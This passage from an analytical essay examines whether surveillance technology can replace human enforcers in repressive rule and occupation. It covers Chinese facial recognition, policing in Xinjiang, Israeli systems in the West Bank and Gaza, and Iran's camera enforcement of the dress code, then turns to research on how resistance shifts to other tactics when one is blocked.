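The equation also implies that facial recognition had little effect on average unrest. W averages zero, so the last term roughly cancels out over many quarters, leaving the effect of A alone. Before rounding, that effect is −0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 fewer events a quarter in a prefecture that averages 2.4. With all the controls, it is indistinguishable from zero. This estimate probably understates the benefit, because police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. Still, the evidence that facial recognition shrinks the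 peaks of unrest is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces unrest in general. Smaller peaks would be valuable to an occupier, whose garrison has to be large enough for the worst week of the year.

The effect also varies by type of unrest. It is clearest for protests, where a one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the influence of the weather by about a third. It was close to zero for public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of leader. That makes sense if the technology works by identifying people in a crowd, because someone who signs a petition has already given a name.

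Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a paper on Sfera, a Russian facial recognition system that police have reportedly used to identify people from earlier protests and arrest them before the next one.

China's purchases may also make this kind of surveillance cheaper for other governments. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, and were about three times as likely to begin exporting as companies that won other government contracts in similar places. Governments that buy the technology later would get a better product without paying for its early development.

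### Fewer police or better-informed police

If machines replaced enforcers, police forces should shrink or cost less after buying them. Beraja and colleagues report that hiring was significantly lower a year after a police department bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols.

The fall in hiring is small relative to the size of the police force. One standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts was associated with 0.072 standard deviations fewer hires, or about 6 fewer officers a year in a prefecture that hires 59. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. China has roughly two million police, or nearly 6,000 per prefecture, so 6 fewer recruits is about a tenth of a percent of the force. The share of desk jobs among new hires rose by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that the systems created some work as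 well as saving some, since analysts have to check matches and decide what to do about them.

Digital surveillance seems to have raised police budgets rather than cut them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compares Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. After adopting them, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't identify opponents has to keep everyone content, but surveillance lets the dictator arrest opponents and spend less on everyone else. The informing model of Berman and colleagues has a similar implication.

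Counties may have adopted the systems as part of a wider security campaign that would itself have raised spending and arrests. But if Xu is right, surveillance can lower the total cost of ruling even while the police become more expensive. A conqueror who never intended to provide schools or clinics would not get that saving.

Evidence from ordinary crime also suggests that cameras make police more effective but do not make them unnecessary. City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* reports a working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams on Flock, an American company known for its license plate cameras. Motor vehicle theft fell by roughly a tenth when police agencies adopted the technology, and the agencies may have solved more cases.

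The studies suggest that surveillance and remote force make enforcers more productive rather than replace them. Facial recognition in China supported a very large police force, phone coverage in Iraq supported an army, and the drones in Pakistan left control of the ground to others. None of the researchers observed a government that withdrew its enforcers and relied on machines to control the population. *AI-tocracy* also largely omits Xinjiang, the most heavily policed case, because its main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the security contracts there.

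A gain in productivity could still save an occupier a lot of labor. Facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. If it also let an occupier cut its force by a quarter, which is a generous assumption, the 500,000 enforcers that the 20-per-1,000 rule implied for Iraq would fall to 375,000. Newer systems might do better, since the Chinese data end in 2020, before software could read and summarize a whole population's messages. Such software would improve identification much more than arrests, searches and guard duty, which facial recognition left to the police.

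## Automated policing in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and Iran

Facial recognition helped Chinese police contain ordinary local protests. Governments have used automated enforcement for a harder task in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and Iran, where many people reject their rule altogether. Of the three, only the Palestinian territories are under occupation in the strict sense, though many Uyghurs see Chinese rule in Xinjiang as an occupation too.

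### Xinjiang's cameras and police posts

Xinjiang is a region of about 24 million people in northwestern China. Nearly half of them are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. In July 2009 riots in the capital, Urumqi, overwhelmed the local police, and Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities. Attacks by Uyghur militants followed, including a 2014 bombing that killed 43 people at an Urumqi market.

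Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016 and copied a system he had built in Tibet. Its core was a dense network of small police posts, which the government calls convenience police stations. They stand every 300 to 500 meters in the centers of large cities, and each monitors its own zone. China Brief's *Chen Quanguo* estimates that Xinjiang had about 7,500 of them by 2017, or one for every 3,100 inhabitants.

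Zenz (2018), in written testimony to a committee of the U.S. Congress, reports that Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If they worked eight-hour shifts, each person on duty would have had about 480 cameras, too many to watch, so most of the video was useful only if software searched it or an officer looked something up later. Far more people, about 86,000, worked on the ground in grid management, which divides a city into small zones and assigns staff to each. That is about 14 people for each of Urumqi's 6,281 zones, although the total includes volunteers as well as police.

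Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) connects these cameras and people. Carrdus (2023), in *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, describes how it can lead to a detention:

1. Cameras record where people go, and other systems record their phone and internet use, electricity consumption and package deliveries. Police and neighborhood staff visit homes and use a phone app to enter what they learn, such as whether someone prays, smokes or has contacts abroad.
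2. The software picks out people it rates as suspicious and sends their names to the police.
3. Officers find these people and question or detain them.
4. A local Party committee can then send a detainee to an internment camp without a charge, a lawyer or a court hearing. Police can also bring criminal charges, and Chinese courts convict more than 99.9 percent of defendants.

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Software produced the list, but people had to track down almost 3,500 suspects a day. Many were probably false positives by ordinary standards, because the authorities treated habits such as frequent prayer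 as warning signs.

### How many people the system employs

Xinjiang doesn't publish its number of police, so Zenz estimated it from job advertisements. He assumed that the region had 21,480 officers in 2007, which is 75 percent of the national average per inhabitant. He also assumed that the authorities filled 75 percent of the police jobs they advertised between 2008 and August 2017, and that 3 percent of officers left each year. This gives 112,886 police, or 478 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with an estimated 212 for China as a whole.

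The estimate may assume that too many of the advertised jobs were filled. The authorities filled 86 percent of the places in nine recruitment rounds for assistant police in 2016, but only 63 percent in 12 rounds in 2017. If they filled 60 percent over the whole period, the estimate would fall to about 400 per 100,000, still nearly twice the national figure. Beijing has sanctioned Zenz and disputes his research, but this estimate is based on the government's own advertisements.

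Most of the growth came after Chen arrived. In his first 12 months, the authorities advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. About 86 percent were for assistant police, who work on short contracts. They patrol, check identity cards, search phones and watch video. According to Carrdus, they can't make arrests, so the system also needs regular officers.

A rate of 478 per 100,000 is a force density of 4.8 per 1,000, well below the 20 in the U.S. Army's manual. But this leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command. One news report put its strength in Xinjiang at 70,000 in 2013, and others have mentioned 200,000. Adding it would raise the total density to between 8 and 13 per 1,000. The lower end is more plausible. Carrdus defends the higher number by multiplying seven units by 30,000 soldiers each, but he also describes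 these units as similar to regiments, which have a few thousand soldiers at most. Even 8 per 1,000 is a lot for a region with almost no armed movement left to fight, since India used 5.7 per 1,000 against the insurgents in Punjab.

Many of the recruits are Uyghurs. Advertised pay for an assistant averaged about 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, compared with about 3,100 at small private employers in Xinjiang in 2015, and few of the jobs required more than a high school education. China Brief describes the hiring as a way to employ the people most likely to rebel while using them to watch their neighbors. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold 2020) likewise describes the jobs themselves as a stability measure. Carrdus also cites accounts of Uyghur officers who faced internment if they tried to resign. Xinjiang's rulers therefore still depended on collaborators, even though they had one of the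 most advanced surveillance systems in the world.

### What the security budget bought

Xinjiang's spending on domestic security rose from 5.45 billion yuan in 2007 to 30.05 billion in 2016 and 57.95 billion in 2017, according to China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending*. Spending per person in 2017 was 2,417 yuan, or about $380, more than three times the average for Chinese provinces. Adjusted for local prices and wages, it was 32 percent higher than in the United States.

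Cameras and police wages explain little of the increase. Filling all 97,629 police jobs advertised in Chen's first year, at an assistant's average wage, would have cost about 5.5 billion yuan a year, but the budget grew by 27.9 billion. China Brief's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* finds that nearly 20 billion of the growth fell in the categories that pay for almost all construction of security facilities. Spending on prisons doubled, while spending on courts declined. The doubling of the budget therefore mainly shows what mass detention costs. Surveillance made it easier to choose whom to detain, but the state still had to build facilities and employ guards to hold them.

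The official total also understates the cost of control. Jamestown Foundation's *Corralling the People's Armed Police* says the central government pays for much of the paramilitary force in restive regions. Shops and offices also had to buy metal detectors, alarms and reinforced doors or hire guards, and checkpoints nearly doubled travel times. Private investment in Xinjiang fell by nearly 100 billion yuan in 2016, more than three times that year's security budget. China Brief attributes the region's economic trouble largely to the security measures. Chen took office only in August 2016, so his program can't explain most of the fall, though his predecessor's campaign may explain some of it.

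In 2022 the governments of Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang still spent on average about 1,840 yuan more per inhabitant on internal security than those of other provinces. Xinjiang's spending has become harder to examine. In its public accounts for 2025, the *2025年度部门决算公开说明*, the Xinjiang Public Security Department reports a total of about 1.58 billion yuan but declines to disclose even what it does. This total doesn't mean that the cost has collapsed, because it covers only one department, and counties and prefectures did most of the spending in 2017.

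Beijing also pays for much else in the region. Xinhua's *China central government allocates more than 4 trillion yuan to Xinjiang* (2025), reporting on an official white paper, puts central transfers at 543 billion yuan in 2024. The Xinjiang Finance Department's annual budget report, *关于 2025 年自治区预算执行情况和 2026 年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026), puts the region's own budget revenue at 266 billion yuan in 2025, up from 148 billion in 2020. Most of the transfers pay for ordinary government rather than repression. Still, Beijing spends far more on Xinjiang than it collects there in tax. The region's oil, gas, coal and position on trade routes to Central Asia may be worth the difference.

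### Beijing's account and the end of the attacks

The Chinese government denies that it ran internment camps. At a United Nations meeting in August 2018, an official said that people guilty of minor offenses were attending vocational training centers. The region's governor said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. Xinjiang's financial accounts don't fit this story, since spending on vocational education fell in 2017 as the building program began. The number of poor people who found work barely rose, from 57,800 in 2016 to 58,500 in 2017.

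Beijing also claims that its measures stopped terrorism. According to a government white paper of March 2019, there were thousands of attacks between 1990 and the end of 2016 and none in the following two years. But in February 2017 attackers killed five people in Pishan County before armed police shot them. Independent researchers mostly agree that large attacks ended. The last major one, according to China Brief, was a stabbing at a coal mine in September 2015 that killed 50 people.

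But the coal mine attack took place 11 months before Chen took office, so his police posts can't have begun the calm, though they may have prolonged it. The mass detentions also make it hard to credit the cameras with the calm, since detaining so many people might have stopped most attacks without facial recognition. Carrdus cites an estimate that the authorities have detained 1.8 million people since 2016, close to one in six of the region's Uyghurs and other Turkic people.

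Associated Press reporters visiting Xinjiang in 2021 found that many of the checkpoints were gone and police were less visible, but residents were still afraid to speak. Prisons took over part of the camps' role. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that prosecutors in Xinjiang had charged more than 540,000 people since 2017.

### Pei's case for labor over technology

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China relies mainly on organization and labor. The Communist Party has branches in workplaces, universities and neighborhoods, through which it can recruit informants. Using figures published by local governments, Pei estimates that China has 10 to 15 million informants, around 1 percent of the population. The country's specialized political police force is small, so ordinary police, employers and neighborhood committees do much of the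 watching.

He also argues from timing, since Chinese police kept order through the 1990s and early 2000s, before they had many cameras. If he is right, a dictator who bought the same equipment without the Party's organization would get much less from it.

Both the staffing in Xinjiang and the content of the IJOP support his view. Someone has to visit a family to learn some of what the IJOP records, such as that the grandfather has stopped drinking. Zenz similarly concludes that official claims overstate digital policing in Xinjiang and that policing there still relies on large-scale recruitment.

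Pei seems to overstate his case. *AI-tocracy* found that facial recognition reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests, and that police departments hired slightly fewer people after buying it. In one week, the IJOP flagged more than 24,000 people in a region where many villagers would have refused to denounce anyone to a Chinese officer. Pei acknowledges that many informants report little of value, so their number is a poor measure of their importance, and a few well-placed cameras might contribute more than thousands of such informants.

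The timing argument also has a weakness, because order in the 1990s shows that labor can be enough, but not that a newer system still needs as much of it. Pei's case is strongest for home visits, persuasion and arrests, and weaker for identification, where machines have probably taken over more of the work. Most of his evidence also predates software that can read messages and hold a conversation, two of the main things informants do.

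### Health codes and the protests of 2022

China's response to COVID-19 applied automated enforcement to almost its whole population. From February 2020, cities gave residents a green, yellow or red code on their phones, depending on their test results and movements. People needed a green code to take a train or enter a shop. The software could confine a person without a police officer, but it required many workers. The government said early in 2020 that about four million neighborhood workers were carrying out its epidemic controls, roughly one for every 350 people. They guarded gates, checked phones and delivered food to people who could not go out.

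Officials soon used the codes against protesters as well. In June 2022 customers who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan Province. City officials gave red codes to 1,317 of them, most of whom were not in Zhengzhou. This stopped many from traveling, but it caused a national scandal, and the city punished five officials. On July 10 more than a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway. Men in plain clothes beat them and broke up the crowd. Within days, the authorities began repaying small depositors.

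The largest protests came that November. A fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them or delayed the fire engines. Some residents had been unable to leave their homes freely for more than 100 days. Crowds, apparently mostly Han Chinese, marched to government offices in one of the most heavily watched cities in the world. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and more than a dozen other places, and some people called on Xi Jinping to resign.

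Police then used phone location data and cameras to trace people who had been at the protests, and they searched phones on the street. The protests ended within days. In early December the government dropped most of its COVID controls, including health code checks at most public places. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. The codes had made it easy to stop individuals, but they had also given a very large number of people the same grievance at once.

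### Checkpoints in the West Bank

Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967, and about three million Palestinians live there. The Israeli army uses facial recognition most intensively in Hebron, where soldiers control a district with about 33,000 Palestinian residents and 800 Israeli settlers. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a system there called Red Wolf, based mainly on soldiers' testimony.

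When a Palestinian reaches a checkpoint, a camera photographs his face and software looks for a match in a database of Palestinians. A soldier then sees a color that indicates whether to let him through, hold him for questioning or arrest him. If the software finds no match, it adds his face to the database, and the soldier may turn him back, even if he lives on the other side. The Israeli army has said it does not comment on its operational capabilities.

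Soldiers built much of the database. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that they photographed Palestinians on the street with a phone app called Blue Wolf, and that units competed to take the most pictures for prizes that included nights off. An occupier with enough soldiers on the streets can therefore collect images of faces without local cooperation. This is one of the few tasks in these cases for which machines seem to have reduced the need for collaborators.

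Red Wolf has not allowed the army to leave. Soldiers still staff the checkpoints and make the arrests. After a wave of attacks in the spring of 2022, the army roughly doubled its force in the West Bank to about 25 battalions, according to Israeli press reports. By the United Nations' count, Israeli forces killed about 150 Palestinians there that year, more than in any year since the count began in 2005. Much of the fighting was in Jenin and Nablus, far from the Hebron checkpoints, so the system could have worked perfectly and still had little effect on it.

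### The failure of the Gaza barrier

Around Gaza, Israel came closer to replacing a garrison with machines. It withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005 and controlled the territory from outside, including its airspace and most of its crossings. In December 2021 the defense ministry announced that it had finished a new barrier about 65 kilometers long. The barrier had a fence six meters high, an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnels, radar, cameras, and tower-mounted machine guns that soldiers could fire remotely. It took three and a half years to build and cost 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion), about as much as a military government of Gaza was later estimated to cost in two months.

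When a sensor or camera detected movement near the fence, an observer in a control room checked the picture, a commander gave permission, and an operator fired the gun. Most of the observers were young women doing their military service, and many worked at a base at Nahal Oz, less than a kilometer from Gaza.

On the morning of October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked each part of this system. Its fighters fired thousands of rockets to send soldiers into shelters and used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, communication towers and gun towers. They broke through the fence in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers. They overran the base at Nahal Oz and killed more than 50 soldiers there, including 15 observers. In all, the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

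The Israeli army's own investigations, published in February 2025, found that more than 5,000 people had crossed from Gaza while fewer than 800 soldiers were defending the border. That was about 12 soldiers per kilometer, compared with at least 70 on France's barriers in Algeria. The army acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the barrier and on early warning, that it had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred, and that the attackers had put the division responsible for Gaza out of action for hours. Shin Bet, the internal security service, published its findings the following month. It admitted that it had mishandled intelligence about Hamas's plans, and said that limits on its operations inside Gaza had made it hard to recruit sources there.

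Equipment was only part of the problem. Observers had reported unusual training near the fence for months, but their superiors had not acted on the reports. The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Senior officers discussed the signs but decided that an attack was not imminent. Better software might have given a stronger warning, but someone would still have had to believe it, and soldiers would have had to be close enough to respond.

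The barrier also worked against tunnels, since the attackers came over and through the fence instead. Its designers had prepared for small groups of infiltrators. Hamas defeated it by attacking many places at once, so the small reserve had no way to choose where to go first. Thousands of armed robots near the fence might have held it, but they would have been a large garrison, cost as much as one, and depended on the same kind of communication towers.

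After the attack, Israel went back to relying on soldiers. It called up about 300,000 reservists and invaded Gaza. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, its troops remained in roughly half of the territory.

### Iran's dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, 22, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her clothing. Months of protests followed, during which human rights groups say security forces killed about 550 people. Morality patrols largely disappeared from the streets for a time, and many women stopped covering their hair.

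In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in place of enforcers, who had become a provocation, because nobody could confront a camera. According to the March 2025 report of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, a camera, a police officer or an approved member of the public using a phone app called Nazer records the license plate of a car in which a woman is uncovered. The police then text the car's owner, who may not have been there. After repeated messages, they can order the owner not to drive the car or can impound it. The mission also reported that the authorities had used drones in Tehran and facial recognition at the entrance to a university.

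The police said that in the first two months they had sent nearly a million warnings, ordered 133,174 drivers to keep their cars off the road, confiscated 2,000 cars, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. About one warning in 500 led to the confiscation of a car. In Xinjiang, by contrast, nearly two-thirds of the people flagged in that week of June 2017 were sent to a camp. Iran's cameras may identify offenders just as quickly, but the government was unwilling or unable to punish most of them.

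Women continued to defy the law. By 2025 uncovered hair was common in Tehran and other large cities, despite the cameras and the return of police patrols in spring 2024. Parliament had passed a much harsher law, but the top security council suspended it in December 2024, apparently for fear of new protests. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced that 80,000 trained volunteers would help to promote the dress code. It's unclear how many of them ever went out, but the plan suggests that the cameras weren't enough to enforce the law.

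Fear of the reaction held the Iranian government back more than a lack of information did. It knew who many of the women who went uncovered were, but punishing them all would have meant punishing a large part of Tehran's population. The cameras may have deterred some other women from uncovering, but nobody has measured how many.

### The uprising of January 2026

On December 28, 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of Iran's currency. The protests spread to every province within two weeks, and crowds called for the end of the Islamic Republic. On January 8 the government cut off the internet. Security forces fired live ammunition into crowds in many cities that night and the next, and most of the deaths occurred on those two days.

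The death toll is still disputed. The Iranian government gave a total of 3,117, including members of the security forces. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that tries to verify each death, had confirmed about 7,000 by February and was still examining thousands of other reports. Time magazine quoted two unnamed officials of Iran's health ministry as saying that up to 30,000 people could have died on January 8 and 9 alone.

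The government had an obvious reason to undercount deaths. The activists' total is the best documented of the three, but it includes only verified cases, so it misses people whose families were afraid to talk or had no connection. The figure of 30,000 comes from anonymous officials, and no outsider could check the hospital records behind it. The true total is therefore probably above 7,000, possibly far above. Even the government's figure is more than five times the toll of the 2022 protests.

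Cameras could do little on those nights. Police can use a recorded face to arrest one person at home the next day, and human rights groups reported tens of thousands of arrests in the weeks that followed. Against a crowd of thousands, the state needed, and had, armed men who were willing to shoot. Cutting off the internet may have reduced the authorities' surveillance, because it also disconnected many of the apps and phones they monitored, but they evidently thought it more important to stop people from organizing.

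### How much unrest there would have been without the technology

Nobody knows what would have happened in any of these places without the cameras. Each government changed several things at once because it expected trouble. The authorities in Xinjiang introduced police posts, software and camps within about a year, so historians can't separate their effects.

When attacks are rare, a period without them can also be due to chance. If a region suffers major attacks at random, at an average rate of one a year, the probability of none in two years is e^−2, or about 14 percent. At two a year it is e^−4, or about 2 percent. When China Brief noted in September 2017 that Xinjiang had been free of major attacks for two years, chance was a possible but not very likely explanation. After about eight more years without a major attack on record, chance is no longer plausible, and the remaining question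 is which of the measures was responsible.

Tibet provides a rough comparison. Chen built his police posts in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2011, while Tibetans in neighboring provinces lived outside his network. Of about 150 Tibetans who set themselves on fire in protest, only eight did so in the Autonomous Region, and China Brief found no case there after 2012. This is some evidence that the system worked. But most of these protests had happened in the neighboring provinces from the start, and Chen advertised more than 12,000 police jobs as well as installing cameras, so any effect can't be credited to the cameras alone.

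In Iran, the comparison is over time. Nationwide protests broke out in December 2017, November 2019, September 2022 and December 2025. The last interval, when cameras were most widespread, was a little over three years, slightly longer than the others. Four outbreaks are far too few to establish a trend, and the cameras may have prevented smaller protests.

Observers also see only part of the unrest, because surveillance can silence witnesses. In Xinjiang, much of the evidence comes from job advertisements and budgets from 2016 and 2017, and at least one county later removed its camp figures from the internet.

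The most useful case for estimating the cost of automated occupation would be one in which a ruler withdrew the human enforcers and left the machines in place. Xinjiang came close when police became less visible around 2021, but by then hundreds of thousands of potential opponents were in prison. Israel did this along the Gaza border, where the arrangement appeared to succeed for the new barrier's first 22 months. Israel trusted the barrier enough to move two commando companies to the West Bank days before the October 2023 attack.

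## How resistance changes when one form of it is blocked

Hamas's shift from attacking through tunnels to attacking through the fence around Gaza was a case of displacement, which political scientists usually call substitution. An occupier needs to know how common such shifts are before paying for automated enforcement.

### The substitution argument

Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, set out to explain why repression seemed to reduce dissent in some studies and increase it in others. Those studies treated opponents as simply reacting to the government. Lichbach treated them as people who choose among tactics, and derived three propositions:

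1. If a government represses nonviolent activity more, opponents do less of it and use more violence.
2. Whether their total activity rises or falls depends on what the government concedes to them.
3. Consistent policies of concession and repression reduce dissent, and inconsistent ones increase it.

In an example with invented numbers, a movement has 100 units of effort. A strike takes 2 units and wins concessions worth 6, while an attack takes 5 units and wins concessions worth 10. Strikes give the better return, so the movement organizes 50 of them. The government then arrests strike leaders, which raises the effort needed for a strike to 4 units. Attacks now give the better return, so the movement carries out 20 of them instead. If the ruler loses 3 from each strike and 10 from each attack, total losses rise from 150 to 200 even though there are fewer acts of resistance. If the ruler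 conceded nothing to either tactic, the movement would have little reason to use them, although people also resist out of anger or duty.

Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested Lichbach's claim that dissidents switch between violence and nonviolence when the state represses them. He used sequences of events in Peru and Sri Lanka, which are better evidence than yearly totals because they show whether the repression came before the change of tactics. The data supported Lichbach's claim. They did not support the rival theories that the type of government determines how dissidents respond, or that repression reduces dissent in the short run and increases it later.

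After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, its opponents marched and went on strike, and soldiers killed several hundred of them within two months. Thousands of people then joined armed groups, which took large parts of the country from the army over the next few years. A review of the evidence on coercion by START (2012), a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, had listed Myanmar (as Burma) among the consistently brutal autocracies that were able to deter opposition. The generals had loosened their rule in the decade before the coup, so Lichbach's point about inconsistency may explain why repression no longer deterred people.

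Enough violence can apparently end resistance of every kind. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)*, a study of Chechnya and of conflicts in 71 countries, finds that repression increases opposition activity at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme levels. Beyond some threshold, the opposition can no longer recruit. Xinjiang fits this pattern, because a person in a camp can't switch tactics. But the threshold varies by place, so a ruler who gradually increases the violence may increase resistance for a long time without knowing how far away the threshold is. Reaching that level can also be expensive, as Xinjiang's spending on prisons suggests.

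### Airports and embassies

Economists have measured substitution most carefully in international terrorism. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses because both have limited resources and switch to something similar when one option becomes more expensive.

The main test of this idea came when American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on January 5, 1973. Airports elsewhere soon followed. Hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 a quarter, and they dropped immediately (Sandler 2003, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*). Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study what happened to other attacks. They predicted the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of all types, then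 tested whether the level shifted when a new policy began. They found that the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds, and 7 more assassinations.

Taken literally, these figures mean about five more attacks a quarter, many of them deadlier than a typical hijacking. The detectors probably didn't cause all of the increase, because terrorism was growing anyway. According to State Department figures in Sandler's paper, international attacks averaged 290 a year in 1968–72 and 399 in 1973–77. Five more attacks a quarter would explain only 20 of that rise of about 110. Enders and Sandler had just 20 quarters of data from before 1973 to separate the effect of the detectors from that trend. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement on hijackers in February 1973, which may account for some of the fall in hijackings.

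Later reviews support a weaker version of the finding. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with a moderately rigorous evaluation of a counterterrorism program. They also combined the results of five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department website that rates research, reports that in the combined result hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are hardly independent.

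Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, narrowed the test to groups that had attacked aircraft or airports before airport metal detectors were introduced, since they had lost a tactic. These groups moved toward some other targets, weapons and types of attack and away from others. Criminologists call the move away a diffusion of benefits, because the protection reaches places or people that nobody was trying to protect.

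After the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, attacks on diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the compounds increased. Sandler considers these replacement attacks worse for society than the ones the fortifications prevented. If half of the blocked attacks were replaced by attacks that each did twice as much harm, the total harm would be unchanged.

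Attackers can also change when they attack. Attacks on American and British targets rose after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, and within months terrorism was back at its old level. Sandler thinks groups bring forward attacks they had planned for later, then attack less while they replace what they used. A government could easily mistake that decline for success.

### Cameras and crime

Ordinary criminals seem to move their crimes elsewhere much less often than terrorists do. POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, a guide for police, summarizes a 2019 review of camera programs in which displacement appeared in 6 of 50 studies and nearby areas also benefited in 15. The cameras reduced crime modestly overall, mostly in car parks, and only where somebody was watching the screens. *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2019) found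 no displacement in Medellín, Colombia, where crimes and arrests both fell. The city had not added people to watch the video and prosecutors couldn't use it, so the cameras must have worked by deterring people.

An experiment in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) found that crime fell modestly on the streets with more police or services, but that crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. In a 2019 version of the paper, they ruled out a fall of more than 2 to 3 percent in total crime, but found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city. One interpretation is that people with a lasting motive commit their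 crimes elsewhere, while crimes of passion are prevented altogether.

An insurgent has a lasting motive, so Bogotá's thieves are probably a better guide to resistance than people who break into parked cars. Most camera studies also check only nearby streets and similar crimes, so they would count a pickpocket who switched to fraud because of a camera as one less criminal. Moving to the next street is less useful in China, where cameras cover whole cities. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that crime fell more steeply between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, at a cost of about $6,373 for each crime prevented. To separate cause from effect, it compares cities that did and didn't already have local camera manufacturers, which made cameras more likely for reasons other than crime. Crimes in public view fell more than others, so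 some crime may have moved indoors or online.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Blocking a single tactic can be expensive, as the U.S. effort against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan shows. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, the Pentagon's office for countering improvised bombs received more than $16 billion through the 2009 fiscal year. Other parts of the military spent at least $1.5 billion, and vehicles built to survive blasts cost another $22.7 billion. The total for both wars was about $40 billion, or about four-fifths of what the Iraq war alone cost in the 2003 fiscal year, including the invasion.

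Armor and training saved American lives in Iraq for a while. ABC News' *The Danger of Roadside Bombs* reports that roadside bomb attacks rose from 5,607 in 2004 to 10,593 in 2005, but killed or wounded fewer soldiers. As American troops became harder to hurt, Iraqi soldiers in weaker vehicles became more tempting targets. American deaths later rose again. The Christian Science Monitor's *US losses in Iraq spike from IED attacks* reports that the number of American service members killed by these bombs doubled from 39 in January 2007 to 78 in April.

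Attacks then fell steeply from June 2007. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, credits the additional American troops and the Sunni tribes that had begun to work with them. By its account, technology helped, but attacks fell only when the coalition made progress against the insurgency itself. General Thomas Metz, who ran the Pentagon's counter-bomb office, also praised local Sunni groups for telling troops where the bombs were, and said that troops found about half of the bombs before they exploded (*Various Factors Reduce Roadside Bomb Attacks, General Says*, a DVIDS military news report). His office existed largely to buy equipment, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of informants.

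Roadside bombs depend on secrecy and on neighbors who keep quiet, and both were disappearing in Iraq in 2007. Better surveillance could have the same effect without the tribes' help. The bombs put political pressure on the United States mainly by killing Americans, but if the garrison were made up of machines, a successful bomb would only cost the occupier money. Insurgents would then have more reason to attack other targets the occupier valued, such as pipelines, power lines or local people who worked for it.

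### Working slowly and hiding goods

People can resist without weapons, leaders or even an agreement to resist. The political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village from 1978 to 1980 and described this kind of resistance in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). The village's poor did not revolt, but they worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice, pretended not to understand, and avoided paying most of a religious tax that the state had taken over. There was no organization to infiltrate, and each act was too small to be worth punishing.

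Small acts can add up to a large cost. If slow work cut output by 10 percent in an economy the size of Iraq's in 2005, about $50 billion, the loss would be $5 billion a year, enough to give 500,000 enforcers a raise of $10,000 each. Some of Scott's critics object that he counts ordinary self-interest as resistance, since a poor man who steals rice may just be hungry. The objection matters for understanding the villagers' politics, but the thief's motive doesn't change the occupier's loss.

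Foot-dragging works when the ruler needs people's labor and can't tell how hard they could be working. Machines make that easier to tell for simple tasks. Satellites can estimate a harvest, and warehouse companies already use scanners to time individual workers. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer is holding back, as Brooks argued about advanced economies.

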